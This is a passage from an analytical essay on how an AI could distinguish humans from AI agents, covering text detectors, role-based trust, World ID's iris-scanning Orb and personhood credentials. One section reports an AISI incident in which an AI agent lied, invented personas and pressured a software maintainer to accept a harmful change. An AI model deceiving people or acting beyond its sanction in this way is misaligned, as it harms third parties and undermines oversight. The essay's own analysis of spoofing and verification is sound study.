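The larger difficulty is that a human-priority AI needs to classify the sender, but a detector classifies only the text. A man who asks a chatbot to translate his plea for help sends words that an AI wrote. Disabled people who speak through AI software may do so in every conversation. An impostor agent, meanwhile, can copy a paragraph that a human wrote. Even a detector that classified every text correctly would therefore reject the man and accept the agent.

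Desai and colleagues partly address this by asking separately who wrote each document's prose and who came up with its ideas. When a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or edited the prose, Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the prose to an AI in 81% of cases and the ideas to a human in 99%. An AI that could make this distinction in conversation would be much less likely to turn away the man with the translation. But the study used complete documents, such as essays and stories, and a short plea for help may contain too few ideas to judge.

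The same models can sometimes also name the writer. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews of scientific papers that had never been public, and the usernames behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit members. An AI that recognises a stranger as a particular known person has some reason to think the stranger is human, although a good imitation of that person's style might fool it. Recognition also depends on whether the AI knows the writer's work. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it reported knowing well, and of none of the 91 stories by authors unknown to it. An AI that relied on recognition would therefore favour novelists and people who post often, and it would have to remove their anonymity to do so.

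### An agent with false identities

In July 2026 an AI agent posed as several people at once, outside any Turing test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could solve a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs. In ten of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get a harmful change into a public software project. Using invented identities, it pressed one of the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, to approve the change, but the maintainer refused.

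A computer science student, Sinan Can Demir, had noticed the change and posted a warning, and two accounts replied that he was mistaken. According to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, which carries a Reuters report, he thought his opponent was human "because it was clearly lying to me". Lying had been a fair way to tell humans from the programs he knew, but he hadn't noticed that this was no longer true. The extra accounts were also a small Sybil attack.

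AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. It cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agent understood that the people were real. Still, the defenders had little need for a test of humanness. Demir was mistaken about what he was arguing with, but he still judged the software correctly because he had examined it. A human-priority AI in the maintainer's place might have been easier to persuade if it gave extra weight to what several apparent humans told it.

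### Trust by role

The two best-known sets of instructions for AI models are Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, and OpenAI's comparable Model Spec. Under both, a model decides whose instructions count mainly by the speaker's role, which largely avoids the question of who is human.

The constitution distinguishes Anthropic, operators (the companies and individuals who build services on Claude) and users, who talk to Claude through those services. It defines operators and users by their role in the conversation, not by what kind of entity they are, so an AI agent can be either. Claude is to treat instructions from anyone else, human or AI, as information and not as orders. The Model Spec likewise ranks instructions by role, with OpenAI's first, then developers', then users'. Text in a web page or a tool's output has no authority by default.

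This has a practical advantage over everything else in this section because the software that delivers a message can usually identify its channel, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the wording. Claude can still work out whose instructions to follow even if it is unsure whether a user is a human or a program.

But a role only determines whom an AI should obey. A human-priority AI also has to decide whose interests come first, and the role of "user" doesn't settle that, because both people and agents can be users. Roles also don't help with people who have none, such as the maintainer, who never gave the agent an instruction and was just in its way. The constitution asks Claude to care about the wellbeing of people outside the conversation's roles, and to do that Claude has to notice that they are people.

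The constitution also forbids Claude to deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks. If every model followed such a rule, a human-priority AI could often just ask the stranger. Honest agents would identify themselves, so the test would fail only with dishonest ones, which are the most important to catch. The agent that argued with Demir ran on Anthropic's model Mythos 5.

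## World ID: testing for a living eye not seen before

World ID is a digital credential that people get by looking into the Orb, a chrome-coated device about the size of a football. The Orb photographs both irises, the coloured rings around the pupils, and checks that they belong to a living person who has not enrolled before. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded the project, which began as Worldcoin and is now called World. Tools for Humanity, the company that built the Orb, handed the project to a separate foundation shortly before the launch in July 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tools for Humanity*, but still provides services to it.

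An eye scan doesn't depend on quick reactions, good English or a natural way of writing, so it avoids many of the errors that puzzles and conversations produce. A language model also can't pass by conversing, because the Orb requires an eye. The Orb tests for both humanness and uniqueness. Its sensors look for signs of a living human, and then a search through earlier enrolments establishes whether that person has enrolled before.

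### From an eye to a string of bits

World explained the device in a 2023 white paper, which a site called WorldDAO reproduces. According to WorldDAO's *The Orb*, a wide-angle camera first captures the scene and a neural network finds the eyes. A movable mirror then points a telephoto lens at each eye to photograph the iris in near-infrared light. Most people have brown eyes, which reflect little visible light, but *How Iris Recognition Works* explains that even dark irises show rich detail in the near infrared.

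Other sensors help detect fraud. Their designers first asked which human features a machine can measure, and after some experiments chose a near-infrared camera, a thermal camera and a time-of-flight camera, which measures depth by timing reflected light. A photograph would lack the depth of a face, and a screen would not give off heat in the same pattern as a face. Neural networks inside the Orb use the readings to determine whether a real person is present. The pictures don't have to leave the device, and World says it stores none without the person's explicit consent.

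The Orb then turns the picture of each iris into an iris code, a string of bits that describes the iris's texture. John Daugman introduced such codes in 1993. WorldDAO's *Biometrics* describes the steps. A model labels every pixel as pupil, iris, eyelash and so on, and the software discards pictures that are blurred or show too little of the iris. It unrolls the ring-shaped iris into a rectangle, which cancels out differences in the size of the pupil, the tilt of the head and the distance from the camera. The software then uses mathematical filters to detect lines and edges at each point of a grid and records two bits per point, more than 10,000 in all.

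To compare two codes, the software computes their Hamming distance, the share of bits that differ. For example, 10110100 and 10010110 differ in two of eight places, so their distance is 0.25. Codes from different eyes agree at about half of their places by chance, so their distance is near 0.5. The software tries several rotations in case someone tilted their head and keeps the best match, which lowers the average distance for different eyes to 0.45. Codes from two pictures of the same eye are usually less than 0.3 apart, with a median of about 0.2 if the pictures were taken in separate sessions. If the distance between a new code and an earlier one is below a threshold set somewhere between these ranges, the software counts the eye as already recorded.

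A secure chip in the Orb signs the code to show that it came from a genuine Orb. If the search finds no match, the person's phone receives a World ID, which works through a secret cryptographic key. The phone can later produce a zero-knowledge proof that its key belongs to someone on the list of enrolled people, without revealing who. WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol* explains that nobody can link two proofs that the holder made for different applications. Within one application, the key always produces the same tag, as the tokens from Borge and colleagues' party did.

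### Searching for duplicates in secret

The search for duplicates compares each newcomer's code with those of everyone already enrolled, so someone has to keep all the codes. Tools for Humanity originally kept them on its own server, according to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*. In May 2024 World replaced that system with one that splits each code into secret shares held by different parties. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin open sources multi party computation system* reports that World also deleted the old system and the codes in it.

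To hide the digit 7 among three computers by secret sharing, a program picks two digits at random, say 4 and 9, and chooses the third so that the sum ends in 7. Here the third is 4, since 4 + 9 + 4 = 17. Someone who sees only two of the digits learns nothing about the 7. In secure multi-party computation, the computers do arithmetic on numbers shared in this way, exchanging messages that look random to each of them. They can therefore check whether two iris codes are closer than the threshold without any of them ever holding a code.

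World's real scheme is more complicated and has changed over time. The security firm Least Authority audited it twice in 2024. The second version used three computers instead of two, according to Least Authority's *World* (2024). A further version followed in 2025. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) reports that it also avoids revealing the Hamming distances. An insider who could submit codes of his choice and see the exact distances could reconstruct a stored code by flipping one bit at a time and checking whether the distance went up or down.

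The blockchain company Nethermind and three university groups, in Germany, South Korea and California, run the computation. Neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation operates any of the computers, according to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*. The data is protected only if these operators don't pool their shares. In September 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, noted that the technique alone cannot guarantee that personal data is protected, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

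The 2025 system can make up to 50 million comparisons per second. At one comparison per enrolled person, searching 18 million people takes less than half a second. Searching 8 billion would take 160 seconds, so World would need many such systems to enrol people at a reasonable pace.

### Why a larger register rejects more people

The search can go wrong in two ways. In a false match, the codes of two different people are so similar that the system turns the newcomer away as a duplicate, which is a false rejection. In a false non-match, two codes from the same person differ so much that the person can enrol twice, which is a false acceptance.

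Suppose a newcomer has probability p of falsely matching any one enrolled person. The chance of not matching that person is 1 − p. The i-th person to enrol has to avoid matching all i − 1 people who came before, and the chance of that is (1 − p)^(i−1). The i-th person is therefore wrongly rejected with probability

1 − (1 − p)^(i−1).

This risk is roughly (i − 1) × p while that product is small, so it grows in proportion to the number of people already registered. Adding up the risks for all N people gives about pN²/2 wrongful rejections. The square appears because N people form about N²/2 pairs, and any pair might match by accident. For the same reason, a group of only 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday.

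The result also depends on how the system combines the two eyes. If a match in either eye counts, the false-match rate roughly doubles, to 2p. If both eyes must match, and they err independently, it falls to p². But if each eye has a false non-match rate of q, someone who tries to enrol twice succeeds with probability q² under the either-eye rule and about 2q under the both-eyes rule.

WorldDAO's text compares three sets of error rates for a single eye. They come from Daugman, an algorithm by the Japanese company NEC, and World's early, cautious estimate for outdoor scans. The table is calculated from these rates, assuming that errors are independent between eyes.

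| | Daugman | NEC | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-match rate, one eye (p) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ |
| False non-match rate, one eye (q) | 0.014% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Either eye may match: chance of rejecting a newcomer when 5 million have enrolled | 67% | 10% | over 99.9% |
| Either eye may match: chance of enrolling twice | 0.000002% | 0.2% | 0.0025% |
| Both eyes must match: people wrongly rejected while 8 billion enrol | 390,000 | 3,200 | 32 million |
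| Both eyes must match: chance of enrolling twice | 0.028% | 8.8% | 1.0% |

The either-eye rule becomes unusable after a few million people. With Daugman's figures, it would reject 67% of newcomers once 5 million people had enrolled, and 98% at 18 million. The white paper therefore concludes that to enrol billions, World must require both eyes to match before rejecting someone. At 18 million people, the both-eyes rule would have wrongly rejected about two people in total with Daugman's rates and about 160 with the cautious ones, so false matches are mainly a problem for a much larger register.

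In return, the both-eyes rule makes it easier to enrol twice. With Daugman's figures, the chance of success rises from about one in 51 million to one in 3,600. It doesn't grow with the register, since only a person's own earlier codes can expose him, but the calculation includes no limit on repeat visits. At 1% per visit, he would need 100 visits on average. He also has to disguise only one eye, for example with a patterned contact lens, so the system relies on the fraud sensors to detect the lens.

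World has also claimed a false-match rate of one in 40 trillion. At that rate, enrolling 8 billion people would wrongly reject about 800,000. The claimed rate is almost exactly the square of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, the white paper's figure for the chance that two different eyes come out less than 0.38 apart. This suggests that someone calculated the rate by assuming independent eyes rather than measuring it. World's own test compared 2.5 million pairs of images from 303 people and found no errors. That is encouraging, but even if every pair had been independent, the test could only show that the error rate is below roughly one in a million. World acknowledges in the white paper that it needs larger and more diverse data.

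The assumption that misses in the two eyes are independent matters more than any of the numbers here. NIST, the US standards institute, tested iris software on a register of 1.6 million people and found that some programs, given one eye, missed fewer than 1.5% of those they should have recognised. Using both eyes halved the misses. If the misses had been independent, and a match in either eye had been enough, the rate would have fallen to about 0.02%. The comparison is rough, because the programs may have combined the eyes differently, but it suggests that the problems that spoil a picture of one eye often affect the other too.

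False matches in the two eyes may be closer to independent, since chance seems to shape much of the texture of each iris separately. But even slight dependence would make the estimate far too low. If one in a thousand false matches in one eye came with a false match in the other, Daugman's figures would imply about 2.7 billion wrongful rejections instead of 390,000.

World can improve the software that makes the codes, but new codes can't be compared with old ones. The white paper proposes checking each newcomer against the old codes with the old software and against the new codes with the new software. The old software's errors then stop growing but don't disappear. Converting the old codes would require the original pictures, which World avoids keeping for privacy reasons, so it planned to let people store encrypted pictures on their own phones.

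A false match occurs only after a person has passed the Orb's test for being alive. A human-priority AI that received only the result "World ID: refused" could not tell whether the Orb had refused this person or a rubber mask.

### Fooling the Orb

World does not claim that the Orb is immune to spoofing, which means presenting a sensor with a fake. WorldDAO's *World ID* says that the false-acceptance rate depends mostly on how well the Orb detects spoofing, and that this detection should be judged by how much effort a successful attack takes.

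Fooling the Orb is easier in one respect than unlocking a stolen phone with an eye scan, which requires imitating the owner's eye. A cheat at the Orb only needs a fake eye that looks real and doesn't resemble any on the register, so an invented pattern is as good as a copied one. Even a very accurate search for duplicates doesn't protect against this, because a new fake has no duplicate to find.

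World used this argument to explain why it built its own device. Ordinary phones lack the cameras to detect fakes reliably, and the white paper mentions a widely viewed video of someone fooling a Samsung phone's iris scanner. The chapters on the Orb and World ID describe the Orb's defences in detail but do not give the rate at which fakes get through. World's published numbers are therefore most precise about uniqueness, but a human-priority AI deciding whom to protect would most need the error rate for humanness.

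An attacker who controlled an Orb could also, in theory, skip the eye scan and produce signed codes for people who do not exist. World and other services can respond by refusing all World IDs from that device, but this would cancel the credentials of honest people who enrolled there until they visited another Orb. An AI that treated a cancelled credential as evidence that someone is not human would wrongly doubt all of these people.

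A genuine World ID can also end up with the wrong person, since people can sell their credentials or lose their phones. World's everyday defence compares a selfie with the face the Orb recorded at enrolment. This is much easier than searching a register, because the phone compares only two faces. But the phone might be running altered software or receiving a fake video feed. The white paper therefore recommends the phone check only for "applications with lower stakes" and a return visit to an Orb for more security.

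World's marketing has since moved away from that advice. Zoom began a limited test of World ID in April 2026, and the feature became generally available in October, according to The Block's *World launches World ID suite for banks* (2026). The feature puts a blue badge next to verified people on a call. Jeff John Roberts, writing in Fortune's newsletter *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (2026), describes a check that uses a phone camera to compare the person with the Orb's encrypted record. Biometric Update's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* lists transaction approvals and merger negotiations among the intended uses, and the stakes in both can be high. World may have strengthened the phone check since 2023, but the check still relies on a device that the person being tested controls.

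### Unreadable eyes and easier tests

Some people can't provide the images the Orb needs. The software only accepts sharp images that show enough of the iris, and a complete record contains codes from both eyes, so someone who has lost an eye has no obvious way to provide a complete record. World's group of 303 test subjects included people with eye diseases and defects, but it was too small to show how often people with these conditions fail. The discussion of people with machine parts covers artificial eyes.

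Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* warns that eye disorders may reduce the accuracy of iris recognition, and that alcohol can dilate the pupil and cause false rejections. A failure to match an eye to its earlier record locks out a person who returns to an Orb to prove that a World ID is theirs, but it lets someone who has already enrolled sign up again as a new person.

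World also offers tests that don't involve the Orb. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes three levels, at which people take a selfie, submit an official identity document or have their irises scanned. Each service chooses the level it requires. The first two levels let people without a nearby Orb take part, but World's own objection to phones applies to the lowest level, the selfie. A selfie used to confirm a World ID can be compared with a picture from the Orb, but no such picture exists for someone who has never visited one.

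A human-priority AI would need to know which test someone had passed, because "verified by World" can mean that a thermal camera and several others examined a face at close range, or it may only mean that a phone received a convincing picture of a face. The difference affects many users. In January 2026, Biometric Update reported that World's app had nearly 40 million users and just over 17 million verified humans. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* had pointed out the same gap in 2025.

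### Buterin's four objections

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, examined World's approach in his July 2023 essay *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* He raised objections about privacy, access, central control and security, but did not reject the approach outright because he thought that every known method had serious flaws and that several might work best in combination.

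On privacy, he argued that a register of irises might leak information about the people in it. At the very least, anyone who scanned a person's eye could check whether that person had a World ID. The objection was fair when he made it, because the codes were then stored in an ordinary database. World's multi-party computation has since addressed much of it, because no single operator can now read or search the codes. The zero-knowledge proofs address a separate concern, that services could use the credential to track people.

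He argued that people can't rely on World ID until there are enough Orbs for everyone to get to one easily. World is still far from that. MIT Technology Review (2022) reported an early aim of a billion sign-ups by 2023. By June 2025, about 13 million people had verified their identities, according to Fortune (2025). The Block gives World's counts as nearly 18 million in March 2026 and more than 18 million in October, so growth seems to have slowed sharply this year.

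About one person in 450 has a World ID, or eighteen million people, so not having one should hardly affect an AI's estimate of whether a stranger is human. A valid World ID is much stronger evidence, provided that fakes are rare and the person using it is its owner. An AI that required a World ID would reject nearly all of humanity, including most people in countries where World operates.

Partnerships might change that by giving people more reasons to enrol. Besides Zoom, World has worked with the dating app Tinder, and DocuSign has tested World ID for electronic signatures. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof of humanity* reports that a band has promised to set aside some concert tickets for verified humans. In finance, Roberts describes Bain Capital and VanEck Funds as adopting the technology, but The Block reports that they are "design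 partners" who will explore it with World, and that World has not named a bank that uses it. Bain's crypto affiliate also took part in the sale of World's tokens in July, so its support is not an independent judgment of the test.

Buterin's objection about central control was that outsiders can't verify how an Orb was built. Even if the software were perfect, a manufacturer could hide a back door in the hardware and create unlimited fake human identities. A published design doesn't show that a particular Orb follows it, so the problem remains even if "everything is open source and auditable", as World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, told Fortune. The signature on an iris code proves which device produced the code, but not that anyone was standing in front of it. According to WorldDAO, the Orb is the only component that users of an Orb credential have to trust, but for a human-priority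 AI that component determines who counts as human. The white paper proposes to let other companies build Orbs and to reject the credentials of any maker that misbehaves. This would reduce central control, but somebody would still have to detect the misbehaviour.

His security objection covered hacked phones, fake bodies made with 3D printers, and people forced to enrol on someone else's behalf. World uses a selfie check against hacked phones and the Orb's sensors against fake bodies. The sensors are less useful against coercion, because a person forced to enrol is still a living human whose eyes are new to the register.

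World also planned to let people replace a lost or stolen credential by returning to an Orb. This would help the man in the first section whom a system turned away as a duplicate after he lost his phone. But WorldDAO acknowledges that recovery can reset the tags that applications use to recognise returning users, so someone might collect a one-time reward twice. For votes, World suggests counting only people whose latest recovery was before voting began. An honest person who loses her phone during an election would then be unable to vote, even though the system has already verified that she is human.

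### Orders from regulators

Regulators have mostly objected to how World collects and keeps data, and have said little about how well it recognises humans. Kenya was the first country to suspend the project, in August 2023, about a week after the launch (Meyer, 2023, *Kenya becomes the first country to suspend Sam Altman's Worldcoin A.I.-crypto scheme*). BitPinas' *Huwag Dito! List of Countries Where Worldcoin is Banned or Investigated* quotes the interior minister as saying the suspension would last until public agencies had certified that there were no risks to the public.

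The main case in the European Union is in Bavaria, where World had its European headquarters. The state's data protection authority, BayLDA, closed its investigation in December 2024. BayLDA's *First results of the "Worldcoin" investigation* (2024) notes that the company had by then voluntarily suspended its activities in some EU countries. In the text of its decision, BayLDA (2025) reprimands the Worldcoin Foundation for storing iris codes as plain text from 24 July 2023 to 14 May 2024. It also orders the foundation to erase codes collected up to 13 December 2024 if the foundation still uses them to check newcomers. The order covers codes collected up to seven months after the switch to secret shares, so BayLDA evidently did not think that splitting the codes exempted them from the law.

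The erasure order takes effect only once the decision is final, and World planned to appeal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued corrective measures regarding Worldcoin's biometric data processing practices*. The order also covers data from other countries. Escudé Macià (2024) reported in *Iris-scanning crypto project Worldcoin ordered to delete all collected data* that it applied to scans made in Spain, which had imposed its own ban. Fortune also listed a ban in Hong Kong and an investigation in Argentina.

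World gives people who enrol some of its own cryptocurrency, and Brazil's data protection authority banned it from paying for scans. The authority upheld the ban in August 2025 over concerns about privacy, consent and the exploitation of vulnerable people, according to OECD's *Brazil Maintains Ban on Iris Scan Payments Amid AI Privacy Concerns* (2025). Payment also makes the test less reliable because free tokens create a strong incentive for fraud, as the white paper acknowledges.

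Thailand's regulator went further in November 2025, ordering Tools for Humanity to stop collecting scans in exchange for tokens and to delete the 1.2 million it already had, according to The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data*, which also lists bans in Indonesia and the Philippines. World stopped enrolling people in Thailand without admitting wrongdoing, according to Invezz's *Thailand asks Worldcoin to suspend operations and delete all user data* (2025). Colombia ordered a suspension and the deletion of data at about the same time. The Thai case was still active in January 2026, when the country's Department of Special Investigation and two ministers gave an update on it (DSI, 2026).

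Orders to delete data create a problem for any test of uniqueness. The Thai scans are about one in 15 of World's current total. If World erases a woman's iris codes but leaves her credential valid, it can no longer recognise her, and she could enrol again in another country and count as two people. If it also cancels the credential, she loses her proof of being human over a dispute between the company and a regulator.

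## Personhood credentials: trusting an issuer's word

A service can rely on an issuer to check that a visitor is human. The issuer examines a person once and grants a personhood credential, which the person can then use anonymously. World ID works roughly this way, with an iris scan as the examination. Other issuers could rely on a passport or on the word of people who know the applicant. An issuer could be a government, a university or a company.

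In August 2024, Adler and 31 colleagues from OpenAI, Microsoft, MIT, Harvard and elsewhere made the general case for such credentials. MIT Media Lab's *How personhood credentials could help prove you're a human online* describes their paper as not peer-reviewed. The group disagreed about the best basis for a credential and endorsed no particular system.

They did agree on two requirements. First, an issuer must give each eligible person at most one credential. The issuer therefore has to check whether an applicant already has one, and credentials have to expire or come up for renewal so that a stolen one doesn't work forever. Second, holders must use a separate pseudonym at each service. Nobody should be able to connect a person's pseudonyms at two services or trace them to the person, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

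The two requirements seem to conflict, because somebody has to keep a record of people to count them only once. The solution is the kind of tag World ID uses, a number that one service can store but that is useless anywhere else.

### Signing up twice with one credential

Suppose a province issues the credentials and Ana applies. An official checks her papers and marks her identity number as used, so she can't apply again. Her phone picks a secret number, uses it to compute a second number called a public key, and sends the province only the public key. The province adds that key to its list of valid keys. It doesn't need to record which key belongs to which identity number.

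Computing the public key from the secret has to be easy, but reversing the computation has to be very hard. One common method raises a fixed number to the power of the secret, divides by a large prime and keeps the remainder. In a toy version, the prime is 23, the fixed number is 2 and Ana's secret is 6. Dividing 2⁶, or 64, by 23 leaves a remainder of 18, which is her public key. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to recover the secret from the key with today's computers.

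When Ana joins a discussion forum, her phone computes a tag in the same way, but starts from a number that belongs to the forum. If that number is 3, the tag is the remainder of 3⁶, which is 16. If she tries to open a second account, her secret is still 6 and the forum's number is still 3, so the tag is 16 again and the forum refuses. Cryptographers call such a tag a nullifier. A dating site whose number is 12 would receive the tag 9. With numbers of realistic size, the forum and the dating site could not discover that the two tags belong to the same person, even by comparing all their records.

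The forum also has to know that the tag comes from a valid credential, or Ana could invent a new tag for each account. Her phone shows this with a zero-knowledge proof. The phone picks a throwaway number, say 4, and sends the remainders of 2⁴ and 3⁴, which are 16 and 12. The forum then asks at random for either the throwaway number or that number plus her secret. If it asks for the sum, the phone sends 10. The forum checks that 2¹⁰ leaves the same remainder as 16 × 18, where 18 is her key, and that 3¹⁰ leaves the same remainder as 12 × 16, where 16 is her tag. Both pairs match, with remainders of 12 and 8.

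Someone who didn't know the secret could prepare for one of the two questions but not both, so a cheat has a 50% chance of failing each round. The chance of passing 20 rounds by cheating is less than one in a million. The forum never gets both answers in the same round, so it can't subtract one from the other to find the secret.

This exchange would still show the forum which key is Ana's. In real protocols, she therefore proves only that she knows the secret behind some key on the list and that her tag comes from the same secret. Adler and colleagues mention ring signatures, which show that a signer belongs to a group without showing which member signed. The forum can then ban the holder of tag 16 for bad behaviour without learning her name.

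This privacy makes it harder to replace Ana's credential if she loses her phone. If the province kept no link between her and her key, it doesn't know which key to cancel, and if it gives her another, she may end up with two. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates, so that she only has to wait until the old credential lapses.

### Two things that machines cannot do

Adler and colleagues base their confidence in these credentials on the two limits of AI mentioned in the first section. Set out as an argument, their reasoning runs:

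1. AI systems cannot convincingly pass as people offline.
2. AI systems cannot break the best current cryptography.
3. Therefore, if an issuer grants credentials only after an offline check and protects them with good cryptography, a credential marks a person.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. The premises rule out an AI enrolling as a person or forging a credential, but an issuer could still give an AI a credential, and so could a human who had enrolled honestly or for pay. The premises support a weaker conclusion, that a person was behind the enrolment if the issuer was honest and careful.

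The second premise is the safer of the two. It depends on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, for which no efficient method is known. But it covers only attacks on the mathematics. An AI can still copy Ana's secret by breaking into her phone, or add keys to the list by breaking into the province's server.

The first premise is plausible for software, which has no body to send to an office. A robot would need a face, hands and a voice good enough to convince a clerk in person, which is much harder than fooling a camera. Even if progress in robotics made this possible, an issuer that required a birth record would turn the robot away, because robots don't have one. An issuer that only looked for a body in the room, like the organisers of the 2017 party, would have no other check to stop it.

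The offline check may also have happened long ago and somewhere else. Adler and colleagues allow an issuer to accept a passport without meeting the applicant, because whoever holds a passport must have completed some steps in person to get it. The first premise then applies to the passport office, perhaps nine years earlier, and the new issuer has to assume that the person using the passport is the one it was issued to.

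British Columbia issues an early credential of this kind. DIACC's *British Columbia* lists three ways to get it: remote identity proofing, a video interview or a visit to an office. Only the visit requires the applicant to meet an official in person. Adler and colleagues warn that AI can take on another person's appearance in a video chat, and they urge standards bodies to reconsider their trust in selfie checks. A video interview tests whether an AI can pass as a person online, the ability that made personhood credentials seem necessary.

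How easily a forged document gets through depends on how the issuer checks it. AI tools can produce a realistic picture of a driving licence, along with a selfie of someone holding it. Many passports contain a chip with the holder's details and photograph, digitally signed by the state that issued the passport. Forging that signature would require breaking the cryptography, so a chip is much better evidence than a picture. But the signature shows only that a state issued the passport, so the chip will pass every check even if a clerk issued the passport on the basis of a false birth certificate.

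A corrupt issuer can make the argument fail even if both premises are true. Sharma (2025), in *Verifying Humanness*, points out that anyone who can cryptographically sign data can issue verifiable credentials, the general type that a personhood credential could be built on. As with the Orb, the signature doesn't show that the issuer examined anybody. Adler and colleagues worry that an issuer might create fraudulent credentials for its own use, or start out honest and deteriorate, and recommend outside audits.

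The privacy protections make this kind of fraud harder to correct. If a province of five million adults had published six million keys, an auditor would know something was wrong, but proofs from the false keys would look just like those from the real ones. Services could reject the issuer, but this would also hurt honest holders, as rejecting a compromised Orb would.

### Several issuers, several votes

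Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, each of which grants one credential per person, so that a person could hold more than one credential but only a limited number. They reject a single issuer for the whole world because anyone who objected to its methods would have to accept them or go without a credential, and whoever ran it would have great power over the people who depended on it. They also reject unlimited credentials, which would protect privacy but wouldn't stop one person from opening a thousand accounts.

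Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, a proposal for websites that admit only visitors for whom a person vouches, gives the bound as a formula. If a site accepts several issuers, and issuer i allows each person kᵢ identities in a given period, the number of visitors N that one person can appear to be is limited by

N ≤ k₁ + k₂ + k₃ + …

With three issuers that allow one identity each, a person can appear as three visitors. If one of them allows five, the limit is seven. These limits hold only if every issuer is honest and can recognise an applicant who comes back under another pseudonym.

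Adler and colleagues argue that three accounts per person are far less harmful than 100. That is right for spam, but less reassuring for votes. In a town of 100 people with three accepted issuers, suppose 26 people get all three credentials and the other 74 get one each. The 26 then win by 78 votes to 74. With n issuers, slightly more than 1/(n + 1) of the people can outvote everyone else in this way.

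A service can reduce the problem by accepting issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each require residence. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check with each other whether someone has already used it. But some people choose one issuer to avoid another, and this cooperation would partly defeat that purpose.

If an AI only has to avoid harming humans, it does no damage for one person to hold several credentials. Accepting more issuers also lowers the rate of false rejection, because people whom one issuer turned away can try another. But it raises the rate of false acceptance, because impostors can also try other issuers and will choose the least careful one.

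Few researchers have studied people's preferences about issuers. Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people, who were sceptical of personhood credentials, partly because they could not tell what risks a new technology might bring. Their choices depended on whether the issuer was a government or a company, what data it wanted and whether they could enrol remotely. Asked to sketch a better system, they suggested government supervision of issuing, credentials that expire and periodic biometric checks. The interviews can show which considerations matter to people, but the sample is too small to estimate how many would trust a government over a company.

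### What a government issuer passes on

Adler and colleagues suggest building on credentials that governments already issue, such as driving licences and passports. An issuer that does this checks whether an applicant can produce a document that matches an official record. It doesn't judge for itself whether the applicant is human. The passport office relied on a birth certificate, and the registrar who wrote the certificate probably relied on a hospital, a midwife or a parent. Security researchers call documents like birth certificates "breeder documents" because people use them to obtain other documents.

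This is good evidence for the people it covers. A birth record exists because somebody reported a baby's birth, which is much more closely connected with being human than an accent or a talent for puzzles. But EU rules define one set of identity data for natural persons (humans) and another for legal persons, such as companies. An AI that accepted either set as proof of personhood would put companies first along with humans.

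Many humans would fail the test because they have no record. According to the World Bank's *Global Progress in Identification*, more than 800 million people, or about one in ten, have no official proof of identity, down from 850 million in 2021 and just over a billion in 2017. More than half of those without proof now are children whose births nobody registered. In most regions nearly all adults have an ID, but in sub-Saharan Africa only about 80% do. In 12 developing economies women are significantly less likely than men to have one, with a gap of up to 20 percentage points in Niger.

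The number of people who couldn't use a digital version is larger. The World Bank estimates that 2.9 billion people lack access to a digital ID for online transactions. Even in the surveyed countries that have such a system, only about 32% of adults said they owned a digital ID, and 23% had used one.

A human-priority AI that treated a missing government credential as a sign that someone is a machine would therefore make most of its mistakes about children and poor people. Their lack of papers reflects poor government record-keeping. Later errors in those records, such as wrongly removing a living person, cause more false rejections.

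### The word of other people

People without identity documents usually have neighbours who know they are human. A web of trust tries to use this knowledge. The organisers first check some members in another way, and those members vouch for people they know, who can later vouch for others.

Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, combine vouching with credentials from an issuer. Trusted authorities issue personhood credentials to attest that someone is unique, and people issue relationship credentials to each other to record real-world contact and reputation. Zero-knowledge proofs let a holder use both without linking their activities in different places. The paper defines security using ideal functionalities, a standard method in cryptography: it describes what a perfectly trustworthy referee would do, then constructs protocols meant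 to achieve the same result without the referee. The authorities still have to be trustworthy, so vouching only supplements the issuer's word.

LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes a 2025 demonstration in which two software developers, Alice and Bob, meet at an event and issue relationship credentials to each other. Alice later applies for contributor access to a software project and presents both her personhood credential and the credential from Bob. Bob's credential is only as reliable as his judgement, but a robot would find it much harder to fool a colleague it had met repeatedly than a clerk who saw it for five minutes.

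Adler and colleagues consider vouching good evidence that someone exists but weak evidence that they are unique. A woman with one set of friends at work and another at her chess club might get a credential through each group. Vouching also depends on the honesty of everyone allowed to do it. If a community admits anyone with three vouchers, three dishonest members can admit any number of fake people, who can then vouch for more. If the threshold is raised to ten, a cheat has to find ten accomplices only once, while every honest newcomer has to know ten members.

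The term "personhood credential" also covers very different checks. OpenVTC's *Personhood Credential (PHC)* leaves the method to each community, which may meet people in person, call them by video, inspect their documents or count how many people vouch for them. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* describes a model in which a developer could use membership of one project as a credential in another, so a mistake by one careless community could spread to stricter ones.

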